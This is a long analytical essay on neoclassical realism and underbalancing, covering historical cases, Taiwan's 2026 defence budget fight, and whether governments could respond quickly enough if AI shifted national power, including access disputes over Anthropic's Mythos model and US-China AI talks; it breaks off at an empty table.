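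Hindsight is a problem because anyone who knows that Germany attacked in 1939 will be inclined to say it was already unappeasable in 1936. Documents written at the time, such as the British Defence Requirements Committee's report of February 1934 or the Russian military doctrine of 1993, reduce this problem because they show how dangerous a rival seemed. They are less useful for deciding whether the rival was unappeasable, because officials often disagreed about that. A careful researcher would record the disagreement instead of picking the official who turned out to be right.

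Schweller also offers no way to judge whether a state's response was adequate independently of the outcome. One possible measure is how much of the armed forces' request the government approved. In 1934 the British Cabinet approved about two-thirds of the committee's request. In 1936 the French government approved 140 percent of what its general staff wanted, so by this measure France was not underbalancing. But generals may ask only for what they expect to get. Comparing a state's spending with its rival's avoids that problem, and France did badly by that measure, but the comparison ignores allies and is unfair to small countries. Neither measure is clearly right, but choosing one in advance would at least prevent a researcher from switching to the other when the results are disappointing.

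In most of Schweller's cases, the state's response to the threat failed. Nearly every country has some political divisions, so a historian who studies only failures will find division in most of them but will not learn whether united countries fail less often. Schweller compares France before and after 1898, but a single comparison cannot settle the question.

### How much depends on one definition

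Eleven cases are enough to show how much these problems matter. In the table, a state counts as united if its leaders mostly worked together or its government was secure. A response counts as weak if it was small compared with the rival's effort or, for 2025, with the increases in neighbouring countries.

| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| United | France 1898–1913 | Britain 1934–36; Germany 2014–21; Britain 2025 |
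| Divided | Poland since 2022; Netherlands 2024–25 | Brazil and Argentina to 1864; France 1877–98; France 1936–38; Russia in the 1990s; France 2025 |

Schweller's theory predicts that internally united states will respond strongly to threats and divided states weakly. It is right in six of the eleven cases, but predicting a weak response every time would be right in eight. A better test is whether united states responded strongly more often than divided ones, and the result depends on how the cases are coded.

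| Coding | United states that responded strongly | Divided states that responded strongly |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 1 of 4 | 2 of 7 |
| France 1936–38 counted as strong, by its generals' request | 1 of 4 | 3 of 7 |
| Russia left out, because NATO was probably not a threat | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| "United" means agreeing that the threat is grave | 3 of 5 | 0 of 6 |

In the last row, Germany counts as divided, and Poland and the Netherlands count as united. The theory then correctly predicts nine of the eleven cases, although nothing about the countries has changed. This row's definition may be the better one, and Schweller allows it, but adopting it after seeing how Germany and Poland behaved means fitting the theory to the cases. The definition would also have to apply to every country. French parties in 2025 fought more over the budget than over Russia, so France might have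 to count as united, and its weak response would then be evidence against the theory.

### Whether it is still realism

Some critics think neoclassical realism as a whole has too much of this freedom. In 1999 Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik argued that realists who explained policy by beliefs, domestic institutions and states' differing goals had given up what distinguished realism from its rivals. In *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics* (2017), Narizny called the approach "incoherent, unnecessary, and prone to methodological errors" and told scholars to abandon it. He argues that realists give priority to pressures from the international system, so if domestic politics can override those pressures, neoclassical realists have to specify when. He finds the rules they offer arbitrary. Narizny defends a rival theory, which explains foreign policy by the interests of the groups behind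 each party.

Norrin Ripsman, Jeffrey Taliaferro and Steven Lobell had tried to supply such rules in *Neoclassical Realist Theory of International Politics* (2016). They sort domestic influences into leaders' beliefs, strategic culture, relations between state and society, and political institutions. They expect beliefs and strategic culture to matter most in a crisis, and institutions and social groups to matter more when there is time to debate a policy.

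The approach was defended against Narizny in an exchange of letters in International Security in 2018 (Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues). According to this defense, states put security first, but leaders facing "the immediate threat of losing power" may give up some of it if they think the damage will be tolerable. Narizny replied that a British government can fall at any time, so "immediate" could mean two weeks or two years. He also thought the condition about what leaders believe made the claim unfalsifiable.

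The claim becomes testable if someone fixes the meaning of "immediate". Suppose a danger is immediate when a government will probably lose office within a year. The British government of 1936 was in no such danger, so the rule predicts that it would put security first. But it was arming much more slowly than Germany, so under that definition the rule fails for Britain.

Davide Fiammenghi argued in the same exchange that even Waltz allowed that states want different things, since some are isolationist and others want to overturn the existing order. Narizny answered that isolationism and overturning the order are strategies rather than goals. He and the neoclassical realists also disagreed about why countries as different as Australia and Pakistan joined the American "war on terror" after 2001. Ripsman and his co-authors credited international pressure. Narizny pointed out that Australia needed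 only persuasion while Pakistan needed enormous amounts of aid, which suggests that domestic preferences mattered too.

Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent questioned how much domestic variables are needed. They found that between 1816 and 1990 great powers reacted promptly to other powers' military build-ups and innovations about 80 percent of the time. Balancing through alliances was much rarer, with only six clear examples, five of them in wartime. They also complained that neoclassical realists assert that states balance poorly, without offering a full set of cases to prove it.

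That complaint is justified, but the 80 percent figure is weaker evidence against Schweller than it seems, because a prompt reaction can still be too small. Within thirteen months of Hitler's taking office, Britain had a plan to repair its forces, yet in 1936 it was still far behind Germany. Rosato and Parent could count that response as balancing, while Schweller could count it as underbalancing.

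Whether a theory counts as realist does not affect whether it is true, but the dispute does show how little of underbalancing the international system explains. Rose wrote that the system's influence may be easier to see from a distance than up close, and underbalancing usually lasts a few years. Schweller needs realism mainly to say what an adequate response would have been, and domestic politics has to explain why the state fell short of it.

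### Whether threats unite or divide

The threat may also affect how cohesive a state is. If danger unites people, as it did in Britain in 1940, cohesion will accompany strong responses even if it doesn't cause them. If danger divides people, for example over which ally to seek, weak responses will likewise accompany division, even if division isn't the cause.

Rachel Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) tested this for the United States in three studies. The first covered 71 crises that 30 countries had triggered for the United States since 1873. Myrick trained a computer program to guess legislators' party from what they said in Congress about the country concerned. If the program does no better than chance, the parties are talking about the country in the same way. In one version of the analysis, its accuracy was about one percentage point lower during a crisis with that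 country, but the difference disappeared when she allowed for how partisan each session of Congress was overall. Crises before 1940 coincided with less partisan language, but recent ones did not.

Her second study used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 and measured how far Republicans and Democrats differed in their approval of the president. The gap narrowed slightly during crises, by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Half of that effect had disappeared by the next survey, usually a week or two later. Polarization in Congress and approaching elections explained much more of the gap.

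For the third study, in June 2019, Myrick ran an experiment with 2,500 American adults. Some of them read a report about military and other threats from China, which she attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. Republicans and Democrats differed least in how threatening they found China when they read the experts' version. The difference was about three times as large among people who read no report, and six times as large among those who read the version attributed to the Trump administration. None of the versions made people noticeably warmer toward the other party.

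These results support Schweller's view of the direction of cause and effect, because if threats barely change how divided Americans are, the divisions are probably not a product of the threats. They also fit his expectation that an outside enemy will not unite an already badly divided country. But the United States is unusually safe, and Myrick thinks threats may have more effect in countries that are small or border an adversary. She also measured attitudes rather than armaments. The United States still has the world's largest military budget, although its parties have been growing further apart since the 1970s.

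Myrick, who wrote *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), argues that polarization makes foreign policy swing from one administration to the next and erodes the advantages democracies have in foreign affairs, according to Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026). If so, a divided state may respond strongly to threats under one government and weakly under another, and a researcher who looks at only a few years could conclude either that it balances or that it underbalances.

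### A fair test

A fair test would start with every case in which a state's rival enlarged its forces quickly, say by half within five years, including cases where the rival never attacked or the state responded well. One group of researchers would rate the danger using only intelligence estimates and staff papers from the time. Another group would rate the state's internal divisions in the years before the build-up, so that the build-up could not have caused them. Neither group should know how the case ended, which is impossible for the 1930s but easier for the arms race between Argentina and Chile in the 1890s.

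Myrick's computer program could help make the ratings of division consistent, because it applies the same rule to every speech. It would work only for countries with an open parliament and good records. It would also have measured little division in Germany over Russia in 2015, so the researchers would need a separate rating of leaders' views on how serious the danger was.

To test the theory, researchers would record how much of the military's request the government granted, how long it took, and how the government's military spending compared with the rival's. They should publish all three results, even if only one supports the theory.

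A test would also need many cases. Suppose that 70 percent of states that are united respond adequately, compared with 40 percent of those that are divided. Even with a difference this large, researchers would need about 42 states of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Testing all four of Schweller's variables would take many more. This would require a great deal of archival work, but Rosato and Parent have already covered the great powers over 174 years.

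### Taiwan's special defence budget

Researchers can avoid hindsight by making predictions about a current dispute. In November 2025 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, announced that he would raise defence spending to 3.3 percent of output in 2026 and 5 percent by 2030, and asked for a special budget of about $40 billion (Brookings' *Defense in a democracy*). A researcher could have coded Taiwan as divided at that point, because Lai's Democratic Progressive Party had no majority in the legislature and voters had rejected campaigns that summer to recall 31 legislators from the opposition Kuomintang. Schweller's theory would have predicted a late and reduced response.

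The Kuomintang and the smaller Taiwan People's Party refused to let the bill go to committee, blocking it for the sixth time on 9 January 2026 by 59 votes to 50 (Taipei Times 2026). On 8 May they passed their own version, worth up to NT$780 billion, or 62 percent of the NT$1.25 trillion Lai wanted. According to Domino Theory's *Taiwan's legislature passes reduced special defense budget*, this version paid for American weapons but left out the local purchases in Lai's plan, including developing a drone industry.

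In August the opposition passed a separate drone law with a ceiling of NT$240 billion over six years, more than the NT$210 billion the Cabinet had requested in June. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* that this law, too, replaced the Cabinet's bill. The opposition's law requires the government to request the money through ordinary annual budgets. Together, the two ceilings come to about 82 percent of Lai's original request, so a researcher who stopped in May would record a much weaker response than one who waited until August.

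A spending ceiling does not itself provide money, however. The Cabinet sent its 2027 budget to the legislature before the drone law took effect, and left these purchases out because it expected a special budget. In September it requested a supplementary budget that included NT$145.7 billion for drones, air defence and other military purposes. Kuomintang legislator Ma Wen-chun objected that the ministry could not complete the drone purchases before the end of the year, according to United Daily News's *國防部追加559億購無人機艇 立委批離譜*. United Daily News also reported that the legislature was due to vote on the request.

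Taiwan's total defence spending is still growing. Janes' *Taiwan proposes USD35 billion defence budget for 2027* puts the planned increase at 4.4 percent. The response is late and smaller than the president wanted, as Schweller would expect, but it is not a refusal to arm. The opposition also defends its conduct on grounds that do not depend on its view of China. Its May law requires the legislature to approve each stage of the spending, and the Kuomintang's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, said it had protected the legislature's constitutional control over the budget (Taipei Times (2026)).

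Schweller and Narizny would both have expected the cut, so the dispute cannot show which of them is right. Schweller would attribute it to the division between the president and the legislature, and Narizny to the interests of the Kuomintang's supporters, some of whom do business in China. The presidential and legislative elections due in January 2028 could distinguish between the two explanations. If the Kuomintang wins both, Taiwan will have a more united government, and Schweller's theory predicts a stronger response to China. Narizny's theory predicts that defence spending will stagnate or fall, as it did under Ma Ying-jeou.

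## Whether governments could decide fast enough if AI shifted power quickly

Taiwan argued over its special defence budget for nine months without settling all of it. A country can usually make up for such a delay if its rival is adding ships and missiles over many years. Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence could shift power between states so quickly that a country would never make up for the same delay.

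To counter a threat, a government has to recognize it, decide what to do, and build the weapons or factories it needs. The response works only if the weaker state completes all three steps while it can still catch up. The decision lag is the length of the second step, from recognizing a threat to committing resources against it. Schweller's theory is mostly about this step, although elite consensus also affects recognition.

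Domestic politics affects whether a weaker state catches up only when the time available falls within a certain range. Suppose the state needs one year to recognize the threat and three to build up its capabilities, while deciding to act takes a month if the country is united and three years if it is divided. A united country then needs about four years in total, and a divided one needs seven. Both would fail if they had two years and succeed if they had ten, so unity changes the outcome only if the time available is between about four and seven years.

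A state that could not have responded in time, like Denmark in 1940, was not underbalancing in the strict sense, though it may have been at fault for not preparing earlier. Underbalancing also requires that the state gaining power be dangerous.

### How long past responses took

| | Recognize | Decide | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from January 1933 | 13 months | 3 years | 2 years 7 months |
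| European NATO members, from March 2014 | 6 months | about 9 years | unfinished |
| Germany, from February 2022 | 3 days | 3 years | unfinished |
| United States, from October 1957 (Sputnik) | days | 4 months | 4 years 8 months |
| United States, from June 1950 (Korea) | days | 3 months | 9 months |

These intervals depend on judgments about when each step ended. Here recognition ends when the government or alliance officially responds to the danger, and the decision ends when it commits large sums. Britain did so with the programme of February 1937, Europe with its budgets for 2024, and Germany with the constitutional change of March 2025, though Germany had approved its €100 billion fund in June 2022. If we count from the annexation of Crimea, Germany took eight years just to recognize the threat.

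After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the Pentagon took four months to approve development of Minuteman, a missile that crews could launch at very short notice. The first Minutemen went on alert in October 1962. The decision was quick partly because amateurs could pick up Sputnik's radio signal, so nobody could dispute that the satellite existed, and partly because the United States had missile programmes that could absorb more money. However, the Soviet missile lead that the United States was responding to did not exist.

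The United States responded even faster to the Korean War. Congress approved the first large increase in military spending within about three months, and by June 1951 the armed forces had more than doubled, to over three million people. They could grow so fast because the country still had equipment and trained reservists from the Second World War.

In these cases the decision took between three months and nine years, so domestic politics could matter a great deal. But even after a quick decision, Minuteman took almost five years to build, and building for AI involves similar delays. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, add that chips, electricity, water and skilled workers each take a different amount of time to obtain, so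 a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power stations. A country that already has large data centres could redirect them from commercial work much faster than it could build new ones. The delay may therefore be short for the United States and China and very long for almost everyone else.

### How fast AI is improving

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete, counted by how long the task would take a human expert. In May 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used software tasks collected by METR, an American non-profit. It estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with the newest model included. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, the doubling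 time was 4.7 months as of February, and two later models improved faster than that trend.

If task length doubled every four months, it would double once during the American decision after Sputnik. It would grow 512-fold, or double nine times, in the three years Germany took to secure lasting funding for its army. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and AISI does not present it as a forecast.

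The length of the tasks a model can complete also does not measure national power. A model that can do a week of programming does not add a known amount to its country's power, and it may fail at tasks that people find easy. AISI's cyber suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI cannot tell how well the models would do against defended networks. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI power by its total computing power and the number of leading models it can field. This is closer to how analysts count aircraft, but it doesn't measure how well the country uses its computers.

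### A head start and a faster rate

Suppose two states double their AI capability every four months, and one starts a year after the other. The leader doubles three times in that year, so it is eight times as capable by the time the follower starts. If both continue at the same rate, that ratio stays constant. But if the leader speeds up to doubling every three months, it grows sixteenfold each year while the follower grows eightfold, so the ratio doubles every year.

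| Years after the follower starts | Both double every 4 months | Leader doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |

In the first column, a three-year delay in deciding would not widen the original gap. In the second, it would leave the follower 64 times behind. The ratio would stay at 64 if the follower then matched the leader's rate, and the follower would have to double every two months to catch up within three more years. A late start therefore does much more damage if the leader is also speeding up.

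The state leading in AI may progress faster and faster, because it can use its better AI to improve its AI further. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which the British research group describes as speculative, applies the same reasoning to whole economies. If AI can do most work, a country can turn its output into more AI workers, which produce more output. The essay models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting level, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the larger economy grows faster.

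If a leader starts with an output of 2, a follower starts with 1, and k is 0.05, they initially grow 10 and 5 percent a year. The leader is three times as large as the follower after five years, six times after eight and eleven times after nine. Nearly half of that final ratio is added in the ninth year, when the follower has the least time to respond. The formula gives the leader infinite output in the tenth year, so no real economy could follow it to the end.

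Forethought also considers why a single country might not pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade with each other and together outgrow it. This would be a form of external balancing and would require many governments to agree quickly. Forethought is more convinced by a different objection, that followers copy technology. It concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying.

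Sytsma simulates a race between a leader and a follower 4,000 times. The follower catches up in about a fifth of the runs, and the leader becomes 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in about half. These shares are weak evidence of the real probabilities, because many of the inputs are guesses. In particular, about five-eighths of the runs include an assumption that the leader's technology improves itself faster the further ahead the leader is, and these runs produce 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps.

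The model is more useful for comparing responses. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower can restrict the leader's access to chips and other supplies once the leader is five times richer. Strong restrictions prevent the hundredfold gap in 11.5 percent of the runs with self-improving AI and 92.8 percent of those without it. Weak restrictions prevent it in 3 and 30 percent, respectively. If the follower imposes strong restrictions much earlier, they prevent the gap in about a quarter of the runs with self-improving AI. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting hard, but both seem to matter in these results. A divided government would probably act late and impose weak restrictions.

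### Reasons to expect a dangerous delay

Even in the runs with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap takes an average of about ten years to appear. That would be enough time for a government that responded as the United States did after Sputnik, but probably not for one that responded as Europe did after Crimea. But Sytsma measures income, and an AI system that could disable an enemy's communications might shift military power well before it changed anyone's income.

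Secrecy could delay governments' recognition of the threat. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI does the research, fewer people will know the important secrets, so there will be fewer leaks and spies. The leading country could then need a head start of only years, or perhaps months. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949, four years after the original, partly because physicists such as Klaus Fuchs had passed on the design. An automated laboratory would have no physicists to do this, but it would still need large data centres, and satellites can detect those and the power lines that supply them.

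Even public evidence can divide ministers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, a seven-month lead means that the leader's models can complete tasks about three times as long as the follower's can. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports a performance gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Ministers can cite the 2.7 percent gap to argue for doing nothing or the threefold difference to argue for an emergency programme.

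*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), from RAND, describes exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the United States had. Those who thought the first country to build this AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

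AI could also make it easier for a rival to keep ministers and voters divided. The German agent Otto Abetz spent years cultivating French journalists and politicians before France expelled him in 1939. An AI system could hold similar conversations with millions of people at once. Making them doubt the evidence might be enough to delay a vote, even if they were not convinced that the rival was friendly. But the government could use the same tools to make its own case, and voters who learned of a foreign campaign might become more hostile to the rival. Persuasion is therefore a weaker reason to expect delay than secrecy or disputed evidence.

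### Reasons governments might have enough time

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled far ahead of the rest. That divergence took generations. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from such technologies mainly by spreading them through the whole economy, rather than by inventing them first. American factories got about half of their mechanical power from electric motors only around 1920, almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, because firms had to redesign buildings and train engineers. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, also expect AI to affect national power more slowly than some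 enthusiasts claim.

Ding's argument is strong for economic power but weaker for cyberattacks, because a small group of specialists can carry one out without waiting for the rest of the economy. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on simulated attacks against networks that nobody was defending. The model completed one attack, on a company network, in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten.

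Followers may also stay close by using models that anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the lag was six to seven months in cybersecurity, which has obvious military uses. Almost any government would take longer than four months to respond. But the comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a secret one. A country that relies on downloads also needs computers to run them and depends on developers to keep releasing new models.

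Legislatures can act fast when a danger is obvious. On 22 May 1940, with German troops at the English Channel, the British parliament took one day to pass a law giving the government control over people and property. In March 2020, the United States Congress approved about $2 trillion in economic relief two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over the coronavirus. Emergency powers can speed up a decision, but they do not help a government that is still arguing about whether there is an emergency. They also exclude from the decision some of the people who might notice a mistake.

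AI could also help governments. Analysts could use it to search for signs of a rival's programme, and officials could draft contracts and budgets faster. Faster drafting would have saved Germany some of the time it lost on procurement, but it would not have settled the argument over borrowing that brought down Scholz's coalition. AI is more promising for recognising threats, especially if a public body such as AISI tests the models. Myrick's experiment with nonpartisan experts suggests that ministers may accept such a body's results more readily than warnings from an AI company that wants government contracts.

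Some countermeasures do not require a state to catch up with the leader in AI. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can threaten terrible damage to a much richer enemy, and only a few people need to make the decision. The leader might eventually use AI to find the submarines or intercept the missiles, but relying on a system it had never tried in war would be an enormous risk. Nuclear weapons therefore give Russia, China, Britain and France more time to respond to a threat of invasion, but little protection against economic pressure or most cyberattacks. Countries without nuclear weapons would still depend on an ally.

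Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can also deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Data centres are vulnerable, and Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has targeted some with drones. Sabotage would avoid the long building step, and a president and a few advisers could order it. But they would have to know which project to attack and when, so sabotage does not solve the problem of recognising the threat. With so few people deciding, a false report could also start a war.

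*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States avoid an all-out race, make its AI industry harder to disrupt, and develop ways of countering AI-enabled weapons. Slow decisions would then do less harm, because the country would not have to match every advance immediately. But the strategy requires spending before the danger is clear, when governments find it hardest to agree.

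These arguments suggest that most large states have longer to respond to an economic shift than task-length doublings imply. The risk of acting too late is greater in cyberwarfare, where a few months' lead may matter and states may recognize the threat only after an attack.

### Which domestic weakness would matter most

Of Schweller's four variables, elite consensus probably matters most when time is short, as it did in Germany and Poland after Russia invaded Ukraine. AI may shift power without an event as clear as an invasion, so leaders could lose more time disagreeing about what the evidence means.

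Social cohesion should matter less at first, because an AI programme needs specialists rather than conscripts. Government vulnerability may also matter less, at least where private investors pay, as in the United States, where Caixin Global puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion. A country without such investors would have to use public money, and an insecure government would then face the familiar dispute over taxes. Power stations and data centres can also provoke local opposition, which a government with a thin majority may not want to confront.

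Elite cohesion is harder to judge because the people who understand the most advanced systems often work for private companies. A united cabinet could still depend on executives who disagree with each other or have reasons to exaggerate. Ministers who trusted the wrong executive might agree quickly on a false assessment.

Sytsma recommends preparing options in advance so that governments can act quickly under uncertainty. Parties could agree, for example, that if a public laboratory confirmed a certain capability in a rival's system, money for defending power grids and hospitals would be released unless parliament voted to stop it. Britain's Ten Year Rule did the reverse by making peace the default assumption. An automatic response would do some harm if the alarm were false, so it suits defensive measures such as repairing software much better than sabotage or war.

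## How governments answered the American and Chinese lead in AI

Most governments have so far responded to AI by regulating its use at home, which does little to counter another country's lead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

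A government could use such rules against a foreign lead by making access to its market conditional on early access to new models. This is hard if it can neither license nor tax the companies involved. Schwab and colleagues also report a dispute about how far European rules reach. One side expects companies to sell the same model everywhere, with only extra paperwork for Europe. The other expects the EU's code of practice to set a worldwide standard, because its safety measures apply to the model itself.

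Rules may also slow a country's own developers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups thought the EU's AI Act would slow innovation. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. These firms had an obvious interest in looser rules, but if their concerns were justified, the Act was making it harder for the EU to catch up.

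### Money for chips and computers

To counter a foreign lead, a government needs its own computing power and models, or some hold over the leader's supplies. The main public commitments were roughly as follows:

| | Commitment | Decided | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 | November 2024 | 1.6% |
| China | 344 billion yuan chip fund | May 2024 | 0.3% |
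| EU | €20 billion for very large AI data centres | February 2025 | 0.1% |
| Britain | About £2 billion for public computing power | June 2025 | 0.07% |
| India | ₹104 billion for AI | March 2024 | 0.03% |

These programmes vary in length and do not all fund the same things. The EU's figure depends on contributions from companies and national governments. China's excludes large sums, such as the 380 billion yuan that the e-commerce company Alibaba promised over three years. Even so, the five commitments total only about half of one year's private AI investment in the United States.

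By the end of 2025, Germany had opened Jupiter, a partly EU-funded supercomputer with about 24,000 AI chips. Britain had opened Isambard-AI, with about 5,400, and India was renting out more than 34,000 chips at subsidized prices. Most of these chips came from the American company Nvidia, so the three countries relied on American hardware as they tried to reduce their dependence on American AI. Japan was trying to make its own advanced chips through a company called Rapidus, which produced its first prototypes in July 2025.

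Britain lost time even though its government was secure. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It said the Conservatives had promised them without budgeting the money. Scientists and the Conservatives objected, and the government revived the Edinburgh machine ten months later. In Japan, by contrast, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced his programme two weeks after his coalition lost its majority, and he needed opposition votes to pass the budget that started it.

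In China, technology companies were reluctant to give up American chips. Regulators reportedly told some of the largest in 2025 to stop ordering certain Nvidia chips. A government that can overrule its biggest companies has an advantage in internal balancing, although the companies may have been right that the Chinese chips were worse.

### Who got Mythos, and when

These programmes are too slow to show how governments react to a surprise. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to twelve American technology companies and about 40 other organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

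Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model before its release and published its results on day 6. The rest of Europe had almost no access to it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies spoke to Politico, and only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model. In India, payment companies asked for access on their own behalf, as Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported on day 10.

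*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) found that the EU was still excluded on day 35. In late May, European Commission officials went to San Francisco, and Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. The two sides then had to settle the terms. One question, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, was how far Anthropic could see into European systems while ENISA used the model. On day 56, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries (MLex, *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*, 2026).

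In mid-June the American government imposed export controls on Mythos 5, the next version, and on Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. Washington feared that users could get around those safeguards, according to IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide, as iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version, while ENISA lost access. On day 81 Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only to certain American organizations, as the headline of Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) indicates.

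On 10 September, day 156, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not given ENISA the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's institute, which had been far ahead in April, did not get it either, according to an unnamed source. On day 237, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to security teams in the American public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

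Europeans asked for the model early, and much of the 156-day wait depended on decisions in San Francisco and Washington, so it doesn't measure how long Europe took to decide. Even a fully united EU would have faced the same export controls. It is fairer to blame European governments for having no arrangement in place before April. Daniel Privitera, who runs the Berlin AI non-profit KIRA, told Politico that Europe still had no plan for securing access to such models.

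Getting access to Mythos was not balancing either, because it leaves the American lead as large as before and may deepen Europe's dependence. ENISA can use the model to find flaws in European software, which protects Europe from criminals and hostile states. But if open models trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity, the EU's five months of effort got it this capability only a month or two sooner than waiting for an open model would have.

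### Washington and Beijing start talking

The United States and China took ten days longer to hold their first AI dialogue than the EU took to get Mythos. On 14 May, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He said they could have such discussions "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan five days later.

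Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The US trade representative said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks (The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced an incident channel and another round of talks in November, on the 27th according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

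An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent in one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other. But Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones were serious enough to pass on. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported in mid-November that the channel's scope was still unclear. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wanted the next talks to also cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

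The rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November Washington announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting mentions this.

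China also has leverage over the United States, because American industry needs its rare earths and other minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought Beijing should hold off on rare earth controls because using them would destroy the trade truce. China appears to be avoiding a fight over minerals to gain time while it finances its own chips.

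### Whether the more coherent governments did more

The ratings below are rough judgments of each government when it made its main commitment. The biggest spender relative to economic output comes first. "Elite consensus" means agreement among elites that another country's lead is a grave danger.

| | Elite consensus | Elite cohesion | Social cohesion | Government vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
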